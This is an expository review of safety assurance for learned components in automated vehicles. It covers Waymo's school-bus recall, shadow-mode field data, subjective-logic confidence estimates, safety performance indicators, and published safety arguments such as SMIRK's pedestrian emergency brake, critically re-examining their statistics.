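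Drivers in the United States must stay stopped while a school bus flashes its red lights or extends its stop arm. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, had long used a feature that keeps its robotaxis from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025 it released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, says that the software sometimes classed a robotaxi that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the robotaxi then drove past the stop arm.

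The old feature had not caused this behaviour before. A July test of the feature would have covered code that Waymo did not change afterwards, but the feature's inputs now came from a different prediction method. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto on safety arguments, gives the evaluation of a previous version of the system as an example of a gap between evidence and claim.

People are part of the surrounding system too. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by American accident investigators, describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026, two months after Waymo installed a fix. A robotaxi stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant answered no, and the car passed the extended stop arms. Testing the driving software alone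 would not show how often remote assistants make this mistake.

Conditions also change, for example when the authorities redesign a sign. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) distinguishes such drift in the environment from "practical drift", in which operators gradually relax safety measures to improve performance. In its example, a neural network helps an aircraft follow the centreline of a runway. To use the runway more efficiently, the operator lets the aircraft stray further from the line before a backup replaces the network. If no accidents follow, the record looks like evidence of safety even though the safety margin is shrinking.

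### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, a component runs in vehicles on the road and processes real inputs, but nothing acts on its outputs. For example, a car maker can install a new stop-sign detector in cars that people drive and record its outputs at every intersection. The cars behave as they did before, so collecting the data adds no risk. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, call these outputs "safe probes".

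A thousand cars that each pass five stop signs a day would supply 100,000 approaches in 20 days. These are whole approaches on real roads, which are hard to collect in a test programme. They are not fully independent, because commuters pass the same signs every day. They also cover only one season.

The recordings also don't show which signs the detector missed. To find those, the operator needs a second source, such as a map or people who label the images. A map lacks many temporary signs, though.

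For software that steers or brakes, shadow mode shows only what the software would have done. If it would have overtaken a truck but the human driver stayed behind, the data don't show how oncoming traffic would have reacted. Developers can simulate the rest of the scene, but *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) warns that a simulator more forgiving than reality hides failures, and that an inaccurate one can also produce failures that never occur on the road.

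### Opinions in subjective logic

Field data arrive gradually and unevenly, with thousands of observations in sunshine and a handful in fog. Subjective logic, a calculus for reasoning with incomplete evidence, keeps this difference visible. It represents what is known about a yes-or-no question as an opinion with three parts that add up to 1: belief b, disbelief d and uncommitted uncertainty u. If n observations consist of r successes and s failures, each part is a share of n + W:

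b = r / (n + W), d = s / (n + W), u = W / (n + W).

W is a prior weight, usually 2 for a yes-or-no question. The opinion also has a base rate a, usually 0.5, which is the probability of success assumed before any evidence. The expected probability of success is b + a · u.

Suppose a detector finds 5 people and misses 17. Then b is 5/24 or 0.208, d is 17/24 or 0.708, and u is 2/24 or 0.083. The expected probability that it finds the next person is 0.208 + 0.5 × 0.083 = 0.25. Each opinion corresponds to a beta distribution, here with parameters 6 and 18, which gives a 95% probability that the true share of people found is between 10% and 44%.

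With these standard settings, an opinion contains the same information as Bayesian inference from a uniform prior. The calculus adds rules for combining opinions across a safety argument. The uncertainty u depends only on the number of observations, so a low value doesn't mean a component is good. To check whether the stop-sign detector meets its accepted bound, an assessor has to go back to the beta distribution. After 4,601 signs without a miss, that distribution gives a probability of 0.9999 that the failure probability is at most 0.002, which closely matches the classical test.

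### Recall by weather and time of day

CUBICS divides the target application scope into situations, such as rain at night, and keeps a separate opinion for each. A combined opinion weights each of these by how often its situation occurs. When it is unclear which situation an observation belongs to, the method splits the observation between the possible ones. If a failure happened in rain with probability 0.8 and in dry weather with probability 0.2, the rain count rises by 0.8 and the dry count by 0.2.

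Herd and colleagues first simulated 5,000 operating cycles in eight situations with known failure rates. The estimates converged on the true rates but remained less certain for rare situations. They then trained YOLOv12, a network that finds objects in images, on 70,000 pictures from the driving dataset BDD100K. They used another 10,000 pictures in place of field data, so the experiment did not run in shadow mode. They grouped these pictures by weather and time of day and recorded whether the network detected each labelled person.

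| Situation | Hits | Misses | Expected share found (recall) | Uncertainty u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.00008 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The problem in fog doesn't show in the pooled recall because only 22 of 24,650 people appear in fog at dawn or dusk. Recall for these people is 5 out of 22, which is hardly adequate, and even the upper end of the 95% range, 44%, is well below the recall on clear days. Herd and colleagues nevertheless place this case among situations where recall looks adequate but more testing is necessary. The main doubt is whether the 22 people are independent cases, since several may be in the same picture.

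When Herd and colleagues recombined the situations, the expected recall matched the pooled estimate of 0.653, but the uncertainty was 0.00174, about 21 times the pooled uncertainty. For bicycles, cars and trucks, the ratio was between 15 and 25. Herd and colleagues conclude that the pooled estimate can be overconfident.

The means have to agree, because the weights come from the same pictures. The higher uncertainty is harder to interpret because every situation starts with its own prior weight of 2. A simple weighted average of the uncertainties is therefore roughly the pooled value multiplied by the number of situations. Five kinds of weather and three times of day would give a factor of about 15. The actual combination rule is more complicated and adds doubt about how often each situation occurs, but much of the factor of 21 probably comes from the number of situations. Splitting the same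 pictures into 100 groups would raise the factor further without adding any information about the detector.

If the pictures were a random sample from the operational profile, with independent outcomes, the pooled count would already give the right statistical uncertainty about the average, because the chance of missing a randomly chosen person reflects how common fog is. Extra caution makes sense if the fleet may meet a different mix of conditions, and then the separate estimates are more useful than the combined uncertainty. For example, if the cars move to a coast where a tenth of the people they meet appear in fog at dawn or dusk, the expected recall falls to about 0.61, which can't be calculated from the pooled figure.

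### Sparse cells, drift and unforeseen situations

Dividing situations more finely soon leaves too little data for each one. Ten yes-or-no properties make 1,024 situations, and confirming the stop-sign detector's bound in each would take at least 4.7 million signs in total, without a miss. The experiment included only one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. The expected recall for this case is 0.33 with an uncertainty of 0.67, so the estimate comes mostly from the assumed base rate. Herd and colleagues suggest hierarchical models, which use evidence from one situation to inform estimates for similar ones.

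Wrong weather labels distort estimates most in sparse cells. If 1% of the clear-day results ended up in the group for fog at dawn or dusk, the expected recall there would rise from 0.25 to 0.51. Under the formula Herd and colleagues use, the uncertainty u would fall from 0.083 to 0.030 because the group would contain more observations, even though the estimate would be less accurate. This contradicts their statement that uncertainty increases with such errors.

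The method also gives old and new observations equal weight. Suppose the stop-sign detector has missed 100 of 100,000 signs when the authorities introduce a new design, and it then misses 100 of the next 1,000. The overall miss rate is 200 in 101,000, still just under the bound of 0.002, although the detector now misses one sign in ten. Discounting old observations would reveal the change sooner, but it would also limit how much evidence the operator can accumulate.

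The combined estimate covers only the situations on the list. If nobody has thought of smoke from a forest fire, its effects are absent from the data or hidden in some other group. The counts also don't show which misses matter, since missing a pedestrian directly in front of the car counts the same as missing a barely visible one far away.

### Safety performance indicators

An operator also needs to know which part of the safety argument a piece of field data calls into question. UL 4600 therefore requires safety performance indicators, which are measured quantities with thresholds, each tied to a claim in the argument. For the stop-sign detector, one indicator could be the share of mapped signs that the component misses without a warning, with a threshold of 0.002.

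*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains what the UL 4600 standard requires of these indicators. Lagging indicators count harm or incidents that have already happened, such as cars running a stop sign. Leading indicators, such as unexpected activations of a fail-safe, are meant to give a warning before anyone is hurt. UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone. It also requires manufacturers to record which product configuration each measurement comes from and to consider revising the indicators when they update the software.

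If an indicator crosses its threshold, its claim counts as violated, but a claim can also fail while its indicator stays within the limit. Denney and Pai add a stated exposure to the definition, for example at most one runway excursion in a million taxi operations. This is still a weak test, because an aircraft whose true rate is exactly one in a million has a 26% chance of exceeding the limit, and one with twice that rate has a 41% chance of staying within it.

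After a violation, the operator can slow the vehicles down, keep them out of certain areas or ground the fleet while engineers look for the cause. Ratiu and colleagues object that this may come too late, and that a large argument contains more claims than anyone can monitor. They propose meta-indicators that check the indicators. One would flag every loss that occurred without a violation of any lower-level indicator.

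### A penalty outside Bayesian inference

Herd and Heinemann (2026) connect indicators to opinions in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*. Their example, run in a driving simulator, is a detector of traffic cones at construction sites. At design time it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall of 95.66%. These counts give the claim about the model's performance a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.0008. Herd and Heinemann then add some uncertainty for doubts about the dataset.

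During the simulated drive, a monitor checks each frame and records a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. After every ten frames, the results form an opinion about the indicator. The method first merges this opinion with the one about the claim, which amounts to adding the counts. It then moves some of the claim's belief to disbelief, in proportion to the violations. This second step departs from Bayesian inference because Herd and Heinemann want confidence to grow slowly when there are no violations and to fall at once when one occurs.

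The penalty can be strong. Three violations in ten frames give a disbelief of 3/12 in the indicator. If the penalty moves an equal share of the belief in the claim, which fits the paper's description, and the added uncertainty is left out, that belief drops from 0.956 to 0.716. Adding the counts alone would lower it only to 0.955. After the penalty, getting back to 0.95 would take about 11,500 frames without a violation.

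More troublingly, if one frame in 1,000 is a violation, the belief falls to about 0.11 after 100,000 frames and keeps falling towards zero, even though the detector isn't getting any worse. This happens because the penalty for each violation removes a fixed share of the belief, while each good frame counts for less as the total grows. Adding the counts instead would give a belief of 0.998.

A violation refutes a claim such as "the detector never misses half the cones in a frame", which is one defence of the penalty. But a claim about a failure probability allows for some failures. A stop-sign detector whose failure rate is exactly at the claimed bound misses 200 signs in 100,000 on average, and the penalty would lower confidence in the claim because of failures that the argument has already accepted.

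A better defence is that ignoring a real change may kill someone, while investigating a false alarm takes an engineer a few hours. This is a good reason for a sensitive alarm, but the operator can set one without changing the estimate of how often the component fails.

Bayesian inference can also respond quickly to a sudden change if the model allows for one. Suppose 0.1% of frames are normally violations, a serious fault would raise this to 30%, and the prior probability of such a fault is one in 1,000. If frames are independent, one violation in ten frames raises the probability of a fault to 1.2%, and three violations raise it to 99.96%. Real frames are correlated, so one badly parked van could cause all three violations, but the assessor can see the independence assumption and correct it.

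The rule is therefore defensible as an alarm, but not as a measure of confidence to compare with an accepted bound. The starting value has a similar problem, because a recall of 95.66% does not make a claim 95.6% likely to be true. Given the counts, a claim that requires a recall of 95% is about 93% likely to be true, and one that requires 97% is almost certainly false. The merged counts also combine numbers of cones with numbers of frames.

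Denney and Pai instead use test results as a Bayesian prior and update it with field data. In their invented example, the backup on the taxiing aircraft worked in 24 of 32 flight tests, so its estimated reliability is 0.75. After the operator relaxes the rules, the crew records 4 violations in 10 taxi operations, which lowers the estimate to 30/42, or 0.71. The estimated probability that the runway markings are obscured rises from 5% to 6.7%. Together these changes raise the probability of leaving the runway from 1.6×10⁻⁵ to 2.4×10⁻⁵. If the operator also delays emergency braking, that probability reaches 2.4×10⁻⁴, which exceeds the target even though no aircraft has left the runway.

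The example underestimates the risk because it treats the other six taxi operations inconsistently. It counts them as successes for the backup, but not as occasions when obscured markings made the backup necessary. If the backup was necessary all ten times, markings are obscured more often than the calculation allows for, and if it was necessary only four times, the backup is less reliable. The calculation is still more useful for a safety argument than the penalty, because it gives the probability of an accident, which an assessor can compare with a limit.

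### Field results and earlier predictions

Most evidence comparing field results with predictions comes from robotaxis. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers and, in simulation, replaced one driver at a time with its own software. The software avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who had started the crash. When it replaced the driver who had to react, Waymo estimated that it prevented 82% of the collisions and made another 10% less severe.

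The fleet has since driven far enough for a rough comparison. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) puts the fleet's distance without a human driver at 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than its benchmark for human drivers, and 92% fewer with serious injuries. The match with the simulation's 82% is a coincidence. The simulation covers crashes that people caused, so it leaves out crashes that only a robotaxi would cause. The field results support the general prediction that the cars would do much better than people, but they don't test the simulated percentages.

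Early field results were a good guide to later ones. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a study of Waymo's first 7.1 million miles that found 80% fewer crashes with injuries, close to the later figure. It also notes that such studies need mileage data, so they exist only for operators that publish it.

Crash rates with a safety driver on board were a less dependable guide to driverless crash rates. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) reports that in San Francisco, Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often per mile than supervised test cars, while Cruise's crashed considerably more often. The driverless records were short, about a million miles for Waymo and 750,000 for Cruise. The rate for supervised cars was an aggregate, so the comparison doesn't show how well each company's own tests predicted its driverless crash rate.

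The school-bus fix is closer to a direct test of a prediction. Waymo validated the new software before installing it in November 2025. A year later, the regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the known violations had occurred after the installation, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The inquiry is still open, and at least one violation, in Austin, involved human error. But the validation did not establish that the cars would stop passing school buses.

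Construction zones caused similar trouble. Waymo had already recalled thousands of cars after some drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway work zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after repeated incidents. The company then stopped freeway rides in all its markets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Days later it issued two more recalls, over closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*).

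This is consistent with the low crash rate, because a good average can hide a poor result in a rare situation, as with the people in fog. These comparisons also concern whole vehicles, so they can't show whether a failure probability measured for a single learned component is accurate on the road.

### What an update does to earlier evidence

Waymo's 170.7 million miles come from many versions of its software. Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, objects that adding these miles together assumes that no update introduces a new defect. The August 2025 release introduced one, after the fleet had driven more than 100 million miles.

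Throwing away all earlier miles with every release would be excessive, because most of the software stays the same. Jang, who wants to set insurance premiums for robotaxis, treats each release as a sudden change in risk and estimates how much releases and cities differ. His data contain 648 crashes in about 116 million miles. In a simplified version of his model for cities, the weight of a city's own record is

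Z = n · τ² / (n · τ² + 1),

where n is its number of crashes and τ describes how much the crash rate typically differs between cities. The rest of the weight, 1 − Z, goes to the average of all cities. In Jang's results, the weights for cities range from 0.12 to 0.46, so each city's estimate still depends mostly on the others.

The same formula can illustrate the effect of an update. If releases typically change the crash rate by about a fifth, τ is 0.2, and a new release needs 25 crashes before its own record gets half the weight in the estimate of its crash rate. At the average rate in Jang's data, that takes about 4.5 million miles. NHTSA put the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week in October 2025, so the wait would be a little over two weeks. Serious injuries are much rarer, so the wait for them would be much longer.

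But the school-bus defect caused no collisions, so a model based on crashes could not have detected it. Waymo found it because its engineers were tracking a more specific event, cars passing a school bus with its stop arm out. The first known case was on 22 September 2025. The company decided on a fix on 30 October and had installed it in every car by 17 November. By then the police had issued 12 citations for this behaviour.

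For a component that only interprets images, developers can recover part of the earlier evidence by running the new version on recordings from the field. Images recorded last winter still represent last winter's roads, whichever detector processes them. This works only if the recordings were not used in training, and developers have a strong incentive to train on the images that the old version got wrong. A team that wants to test on its field data therefore has to set aside a random share of it before anyone looks for failures.

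## Case reports: complete safety arguments that have been published

The stop-sign detector with an accepted bound of 0.002 is a teaching example, with most of its numbers chosen to show how the calculation works. Other research teams have published safety arguments, or large parts of them, for more fully described components. Three examples are a pedestrian emergency braking system, a stop-sign detector from the University of York and an estimator of a battery's charge. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) lists further work on the trajectory prediction in Baidu's Apollo driving software and on learned components in Quanser's autonomous vehicles.

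### SMIRK, an emergency brake in a simulator

The most complete of the three arguments is for SMIRK, a system that brakes for pedestrians on country roads. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes a two-year project by Swedish researchers and companies, who released the software, the images and the whole argument. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle.

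SMIRK activates when the radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds. A neural network then looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image. If it finds one, an anomaly detector checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data by compressing and reconstructing it, which works badly for unfamiliar content. If the result also passes a few rules for physical plausibility, the car brakes at full force.

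The anomaly detector is meant to prevent "ghost braking", which is braking for something that isn't a pedestrian. The project's hazard analysis rates missing a pedestrian as more severe, but the driver can still brake in that case, whereas nobody can counteract sudden full braking. In the stop-sign example, a warning from the monitor makes the car more careful, but in SMIRK a rejection by the anomaly detector cancels the braking.

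The top claim is that the component meets its safety requirements within a deliberately narrow scope: a rural road in clear daylight, at most 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The simulator has eight human figures, and the team ran 616 scenarios with each. Each figure appears in only one of the three datasets. Engineers who had no part in developing the model ran the final test, which used 208,884 images showing a businesswoman, a child, a construction worker, cubes and pyramids.

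| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | at most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Neither version meets all four requirements. The network alone makes too many false detections, and with the anomaly detector, it has repeated misses in too many sequences. Borg and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the component meets every requirement, because their test compares the 2.3% with a limit of 3% instead of the 1% in the written requirement.

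The two pedestrian detection rates are too low because the calculation divides by all images, including those without a pedestrian. Of the pedestrians within 80 metres, the network detected 99.9% alone and 98.0% with the anomaly detector. The false detections also look worse than they are, because about half of those by the network alone were children it had outlined inaccurately, and braking for a child is right. Without these cases, the network's false detections would have been almost exactly at the limit.

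### The construction worker

A more serious problem is that, with the anomaly detector, the component misses the construction worker more often than the 7% limit allows. The detector causes 2,762 additional misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of these are images of him. Each figure went through the same scenarios, so about 29,000 images show him at that distance, and the component misses him in almost 9% of them. The average across all three figures stays within the limit because the component rarely misses the other two.

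The likely cause is that the anomaly detector, trained on two men and a woman in business or casual clothes, mistook a man in work clothes for an anomaly. The detector caused only 21 additional misses on the internal test data, which showed two more people in ordinary clothes. The published analysis correctly names children as the most troublesome group and shows that the component meets the limits for them, but meeting those limits doesn't protect the construction worker.

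The misses also come in runs. If they were independent, about 0.4% of the five-image sequences would contain two or more misses, but the test found 2.3%. Runs matter especially in SMIRK because it permanently ignores any object its anomaly detector has rejected. The share of missed images therefore doesn't show how often, per encounter, the car would fail to brake.

The team also tested the complete system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, chosen from 2,430 combinations so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25, including four with the construction worker, and prevented 23 collisions. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres ahead, too close for the car to stop. Because the team chose the scenarios for coverage rather than at random, the results don't support a statistical bound on the probability of failing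 to brake. Even with a random sample of 25, the upper bound would be 11% at a confidence level of 0.95.

Much of the argument depends on judgement. The 93% comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance, and an earlier study of monitors for neural networks inspired the limits on misses and false detections. The team says it validated the 93% for SMIRK in a feasibility analysis and in system tests. This can show that the figure is achievable, but no step in the argument connects it to an acceptable number of injuries. Reviewers from the partner organisations inspected the requirements, and three of the authors decided in a meeting that two of the main system-level tests had passed. Because the companies were worried about liability, the project removed most of the record of who contributed what, which makes the argument harder to audit.

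### York's stop-sign detector

Hawkins and Paterson and colleagues use the same example, a stop sign detector, in two publications, one illustrating ISO/PAS 8800 and the other AMLAS, so the two count as one case. The detector's main requirement is to find a stop sign in 95% of nearby frames.

The derivation of the 95% requirement starts sensibly, with vehicle engineers deciding how many stop signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles, for example by comparison with a careful and competent driver. They then consider how many signs the car will encounter, how many frames it needs to confirm a sign and how far ahead it has to start braking. Neither publication gives the permitted number of misses or the calculation, so a reader can't check that 95% follows. A detector that misses every twentieth sign in all its frames would satisfy the requirement, but a car using it would be far worse than a careful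 driver.

The data requirements are hard to meet with the data described. The images have to cover every viable combination of four levels of rain, four of fog, four of glare, and three each of ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs, which gives up to 1,728 combinations. The collection has about 52,000 images of 43 kinds of sign, or roughly 1,200 per kind if the team balances them as required. Even with one image per combination, the recorded images of each kind could cover every viable combination only if nearly a third of the 1,728 never occur. The team fills some gaps with artificial fog and with rain and glare from a generative model, and checks random samples of the generated images. An assessor would have to judge whether the artificial rain affects the detector as real rain does.

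The only test result is a plot of the detector's combined accuracy score against the amount of artificial haze. Paterson and colleagues label their version of this plot as illustrative. The publications give no counts of test images or missed signs. The detector is meant to see stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver, but the publications contain no measurements of drivers in fog. The evidence therefore doesn't establish the claim, though the worked example wasn't intended to do so.

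The journal version continues the example into deployment, which the ISO/PAS 8800 version doesn't cover. The car's computer needs a lighter version of the software, which stores the model's weights less precisely. This can make the detector worse, and test results for the original model are evidence about a slightly different component, so the team has to repeat the verification on the computer that will go into the car.

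### An estimator of battery charge

In an electric car, a learned model can estimate how full the battery is from its voltage, current and temperature. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which may release gas into the passenger compartment. The paper by Skoglund and colleagues describes a conventional monitor that can block the estimator's output, a plan for assessing such an estimator, and one set of experiments. It does not include a complete argument or a numerical limit on the estimation error.

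The experiments use a model that other researchers had trained on six discharge cycles of a battery cell. Each input is a 64-bit number. To imitate a faulty sensor, the team fixed one bit at a time at 0 or 1. They did this for 62 bits in each of the three inputs, which gave 372 cases. They then measured how far the model's estimates moved from those it gave with intact data.

Faults in the voltage changed the estimates most and faults in the temperature least, even though fixing bits at 0 distorted the temperature values most. Engineers therefore can't judge how dangerous a sensor fault is from the size of the input error alone. Fixing eight of the leading bits of each input at 1 changed nothing because they were already 1 throughout, so those harmless results provide little evidence about the model.

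The comparison is with the model's own estimates, so it doesn't show how accurate they are. A model whose estimates were always 20 percentage points too low could do very well in this test. The data also cover only discharging, while the worst hazard arises during charging. Skoglund and colleagues believe the results are illustrative of charging too, but they didn't test this. They also leave the evaluation of the monitor to future work, although the safety of the design depends mostly on the monitor.

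### Notebooks for evidence about test data

All three cases depend on evidence that data scientists produce, but most tools for safety arguments are made for safety engineers. *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) presents pyAC, a Python framework meant to close this gap. It works in Jupyter notebooks, which many data scientists use every day to combine text, code and the code's results in one document.

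pyAC links each claim to measures that could support it, and each measure to one or more blueprints, which are notebooks with step-by-step instructions and code. In the published example, the claim is that the team has reduced defects in its test data as far as reasonably practicable. One measure is to find and correct wrong labels on images of traffic signs. The blueprint uses a method called confident learning to list labels that are probably wrong, and people then check them. The completed notebook records the data and model versions, along with the team's conclusion about the claim. An assessor can read it or rerun the code, and the team can transfer the result to the tool that holds the rest of the argument.

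The example gives no actual evidence, because the numbers of suspicious and wrong labels are placeholders. Even with real numbers, it would support only the ALARP claim, because correcting wrong labels doesn't show how many remain.

Still, the approach addresses a weakness of arguments that people assemble by hand. After each change, a notebook could recalculate every SMIRK requirement for every human figure, using limits copied directly from the requirements. The construction worker's results and the mismatch between 1% and 3% would then be hard to overlook.

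### The cases compared

| | SMIRK | York's stop-sign detector | Battery estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical limit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Derived from acceptable risk | No | Described, without figures | No |
| Confidence level for the test result | No | No | No |
| Wrong labels | The simulator supplies the labels | Trained labellers and spot checks, no error rate | No error rate |
| Use outside the scope | Anomaly detector, no estimate of frequency | Monitoring required, no estimate of frequency | Monitoring required, no estimate of frequency |
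| Evidence meets the claim | Not as the requirements are written | Can't be judged | No top claim |

Two of the three cases state a numerical limit, but none gives a confidence level for its test result. None includes label errors or use outside the scope in a failure probability. Leaving out label errors is easiest to justify for SMIRK, because its simulator records where each pedestrian is placed. SMIRK's anomaly detector shows how hard it is to cover use outside the scope. An early version examined the whole image and detected nightfall or heavy fog well, but couldn't distinguish a cone from a person. The final version examines only the area around the detected object. This checks the object better, but the team lost a promising way to check the weather.

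A confidence level would be easy to calculate for SMIRK, but it could be misread. If the images were independent, the upper bound on the miss rate within 50 metres would be about 3.5% at a confidence level of 0.95, close to the observed rate. But all the pedestrian images show the same three figures. Even if these were a random sample of real pedestrians and the component had met its limits for all three, the upper bound on the share of pedestrians for whom it fails would be 63% at the same confidence level. This would matter if someone wanted to apply the argument to a real road, but it doesn't affect the claim about the simulator, which contains only eight human figures.

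The lack of statistics extends beyond machine learning. *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (2024) cites an earlier review of safety evidence in general, which found that most assessments of it were qualitative. But the lack can be avoided. Dong and colleagues derive numerical requirements for a learned component from the safety targets of the whole system. Their estimates have problems, but a reader can at least compare them with a target.

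### What case reports can show

These reports show that a team can build a structured argument for a learned component, and roughly what it takes. SMIRK's argument needed 34 documents, datasets and other items, and 185 gigabytes of data, to cover a road that is empty except for at most one pedestrian. An argument for a city street would need far more. The reports also let outsiders find mistakes. Borg and colleagues published enough detail for a reader to discover that their component often misses the construction worker, which is a good reason to trust their report more than one that gives only a favourable summary.

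The published cases can't show that systems with complete safety arguments have fewer accidents. SMIRK has never been on a road, York's detector is a worked example and the battery experiments used recorded data. Paterson and colleagues describe the published uses of AMLAS as some evidence that it can be applied, and say that they are still evaluating it. One of the systems it was used on, which helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer, has reached clinical use. Deployment revealed that this system can correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The original analysis had missed this hazard, and the team then reviewed it. This suggests that the argument was useful because it gave the team something to correct, but it doesn't show how patients would have fared without it.

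*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) reports critics' objection that written safety arguments can do harm by giving a false sense of assurance, because they are very difficult to write adequately or review effectively. SMIRK's mismatched limit illustrates the concern, since it remained in a published paper whose authors had relied on peer review to check the argument.

Accident records could in principle show whether safety arguments make systems safer, but the comparison would be difficult. Regulators tend to require arguments for the most dangerous systems, which would make the arguments look ineffective. Careful companies are probably more likely to write good arguments, and their products might have been safer anyway. A fair study would have to compare similar systems in similar use, with accidents frequent enough to reveal a difference.

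## Expert review: how much confidence the argument itself deserves

Suppose the stop-sign detector misses 100 of 100,000 test images, fewer than the 149 its test allows. An assessor can quickly check the binomial calculation. But no test shows whether "public streets in Germany" correctly describes where the cars will drive, or whether the argument omits a claim it needs. People have to judge these things, and they overlook mistakes. The reviewers of SMIRK's emergency brake, for example, didn't notice that a limit of 3% had replaced the required 1%.

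### Context, evidence and inference

In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd look for such mistakes with a method that Hawkins, Kelly, Knight and Graydon published in 2011. The developers write a second argument about how far to trust the safety argument. It covers the safety argument's unsupported assertions that the stated context is valid, that a piece of evidence is sound and relevant, or that an inference is appropriate. For each assertion, the developers give grounds for believing it, list the remaining doubts and show that these doubts are too small to matter.

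The small argument for the stop-sign detector can go wrong in all three places. Its context includes the target application scope and the definition of a safety-related failure. A supermarket car park may have stop signs even though it is private land. If the developers collected no images there but drivers use the system there, the test result is correct only for a narrower set of locations than those where the system is used. The context also includes the assumption that an unnecessary stop is harmless, which an assessor may reject.

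The evidence can be faulty even if the context is right. The record of where the cameras took the images may have gaps, or the people who labelled the images may agree because they all overlooked the same signs. The program that scores the test may count a sign as found when the detector marked a different sign next to it.

The inference fails if every sub-claim is true and the top claim is still false. The sub-claims are that the detector rarely failed in the test, that the images are representative and that the labels are correct. There is no sub-claim that the images are independent or that the developers kept them out of training. A detector that should fail could therefore pass the test because many frames are nearly identical, and every sub-claim would still be true.

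Burton and Herd apply the method to a network that recognises pedestrians. One doubt is that nobody can fully define what a pedestrian looks like. They suggest removing this doubt, rather than collecting evidence against it, by requiring the component to detect all obstacles, human or not. Detectors of unusual inputs raise doubts of all three kinds. Developers can't define an unusual input without first defining a usual one, they have little evidence on rare events, and they may not know whether unusual inputs cause many of the failures.

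Burton and Herd grade each doubt as mild, severe or outright ignorance. An argument deserves high confidence only if the doubt is mild at every level, from randomness in the world to people's understanding of the situation. The grades are judgements, but they have a practical use. Burton and Herd think a convincing argument may be possible for an opaque network with a simple, well-defined task, or for a well-understood system in a poorly understood environment. If the environment, the task and the system were all poorly understood, they considered such an argument "not conceivable based on current methods and technologies" in 2023. They advise starting in a restricted environment and relaxing the restrictions as field data accumulate.

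### Searching for defeaters

A defeater is a stated reason to doubt some part of a safety argument. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote argument templates for autonomous systems, distinguish two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, such as field data in which the detector misses one sign in 100. An undercutting defeater removes support for the claim, which may still be true. An example is the discovery that all the test images come from one summer.

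Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, makes the search for defeaters, or reasons why a claim could fail, a main part of the review. Developers and assessors look for defeaters to each claim and may write a counter-argument to refute it. They then have to answer each defeater by adding evidence or changing the claim, or accept it as a residual doubt and show that the risk is negligible. They also have to count the small doubts, because ten minor warnings from a program that checks code may be tolerable when 100 are not.

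The method is meant to produce an argument that no credible new information would overturn. That is a very high standard for a learned component, because field data keep providing new information. A more realistic aim is to know which information would overturn the argument and to watch for it.

Teams often record defeaters poorly, so a later reviewer can't tell who raised one or why the team dismissed it. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) derived 16 documentation criteria from 46 papers and turned them into a standard card that covers who, what, when, where, why and how. For the stop-sign detector, a card might record that a reviewer with experience of winter testing found no images taken between October and April in version 3 of the test set. It would name the affected claim, the one about representative images, and explain that snow hides signs. It would also describe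 the winter images the team added, the remaining doubt about freezing fog, and the event that should reopen the matter, such as a plan to sell the car in the Alps.

The card also records the objections the team rejected and why, which is useful when the system changes and an old objection becomes valid. Gohar and colleagues tried the cards in two case studies and left user studies to future work, so there is no evidence yet that the cards help reviewers find more flaws. The cards are also limited to defeaters that somebody has thought of.

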